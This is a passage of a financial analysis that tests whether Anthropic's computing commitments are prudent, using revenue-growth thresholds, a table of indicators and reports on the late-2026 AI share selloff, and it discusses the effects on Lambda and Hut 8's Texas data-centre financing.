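The commitments imply a high pessimistic forecast. If other costs take 30% of revenue, Anthropic needs about $167 billion of revenue to cover $117 billion of payments in 2028 without using savings:

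$117 billion / 0.7 = about $167 billion

That is two and a half times its annualized third-quarter revenue and requires growth of about 13% every quarter for almost two years. Anthropic grew much faster than that in the third quarter, but it would have to sustain at least the 13% rate. The share sale makes the rule easier to defend because Anthropic can survive several years of weaker growth on its cash, though this protection comes from investors rather than cautious buying.

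Amodei's rule would be tested only if Anthropic's growth disappointed. It would pass if the company could still pay its suppliers without an emergency sale of shares. Fast growth wouldn't prove him right, because buying almost any amount of computing looks prudent when revenue keeps doubling. Several measures should give earlier signs of whether Anthropic could pay.

| Measure | Latest figure | Would support Amodei | Would support the objection |
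|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue growth | 47% | It slows, but stays above about 13% | It stays below 13% for several quarters |
| Contracted customer revenue | $10.8 billion | It grows faster than the payments due | It stays small while payments rise |
| Short-term computing | $5.0 billion a quarter | It falls as cheaper capacity opens | It falls because customers use Claude less |
| Unused capacity | Unknown | Little or none | Anthropic pays for minimums it does not use |

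### What the fall in AI shares means for the Texas project

Anthropic raised its money during a steep fall in AI shares. Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November 2026, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 17.9% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Dina cites a Bloomberg report that investors worried about Nvidia's role as a backstop for the industry after Jensen Huang's departure, and about tighter rules for data centers after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

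The fall hurts Anthropic's suppliers more than Anthropic, because the suppliers still have to raise money. CoreWeave and Nebius each lost 8% on 24 November (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). The next day, AI infrastructure shares fell again while Anthropic's rose (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*). One day is weak evidence, but investors may be starting to judge the companies that build AI data centers separately from those that use them.

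In October, before the worst of the fall in share prices, Lambda was negotiating to sell up to $4 billion of shares. Investors in private companies usually look at the prices of similar listed ones, so Lambda may have to accept a valuation below $14.5 billion. If it raised $4 billion at half that valuation, the new investors would own about 36% of the company instead of 22%. Listing in 2027, as Lambda plans, also looks harder, since Ortutay reports that several technology companies have recently withdrawn their IPOs.

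Borrowing has become more expensive too, partly because lenders fear that AI companies have taken on too much debt. Lambda could probably afford a higher interest rate, since even at 12% it would have an estimated $1.8 billion a year left over. A bigger danger is that lenders refuse to lend that much at any reasonable rate.

Hut 8 has already borrowed for its first Texas building, so the fall should not stop construction there. The second building still needed about $4 billion when Hut 8 last detailed its financing. It also faces a new political risk because Texas has elected a Democratic governor who has promised to stop construction of new data centers, according to Ortutay. Stopping a building already under construction would be much harder than refusing permission for one that has barely started.

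Anthropic's cash could help Lambda finance the chips. The share sale gives lenders more reason to believe Anthropic will pay, and Anthropic could go further by paying a deposit. Lambda might have to provide $2.4 billion of its own money for the chips, which is less than 1% of what Anthropic has available. But Anthropic could lose a deposit if Lambda failed before delivering any computing, whereas under the reported terms it can still cancel.
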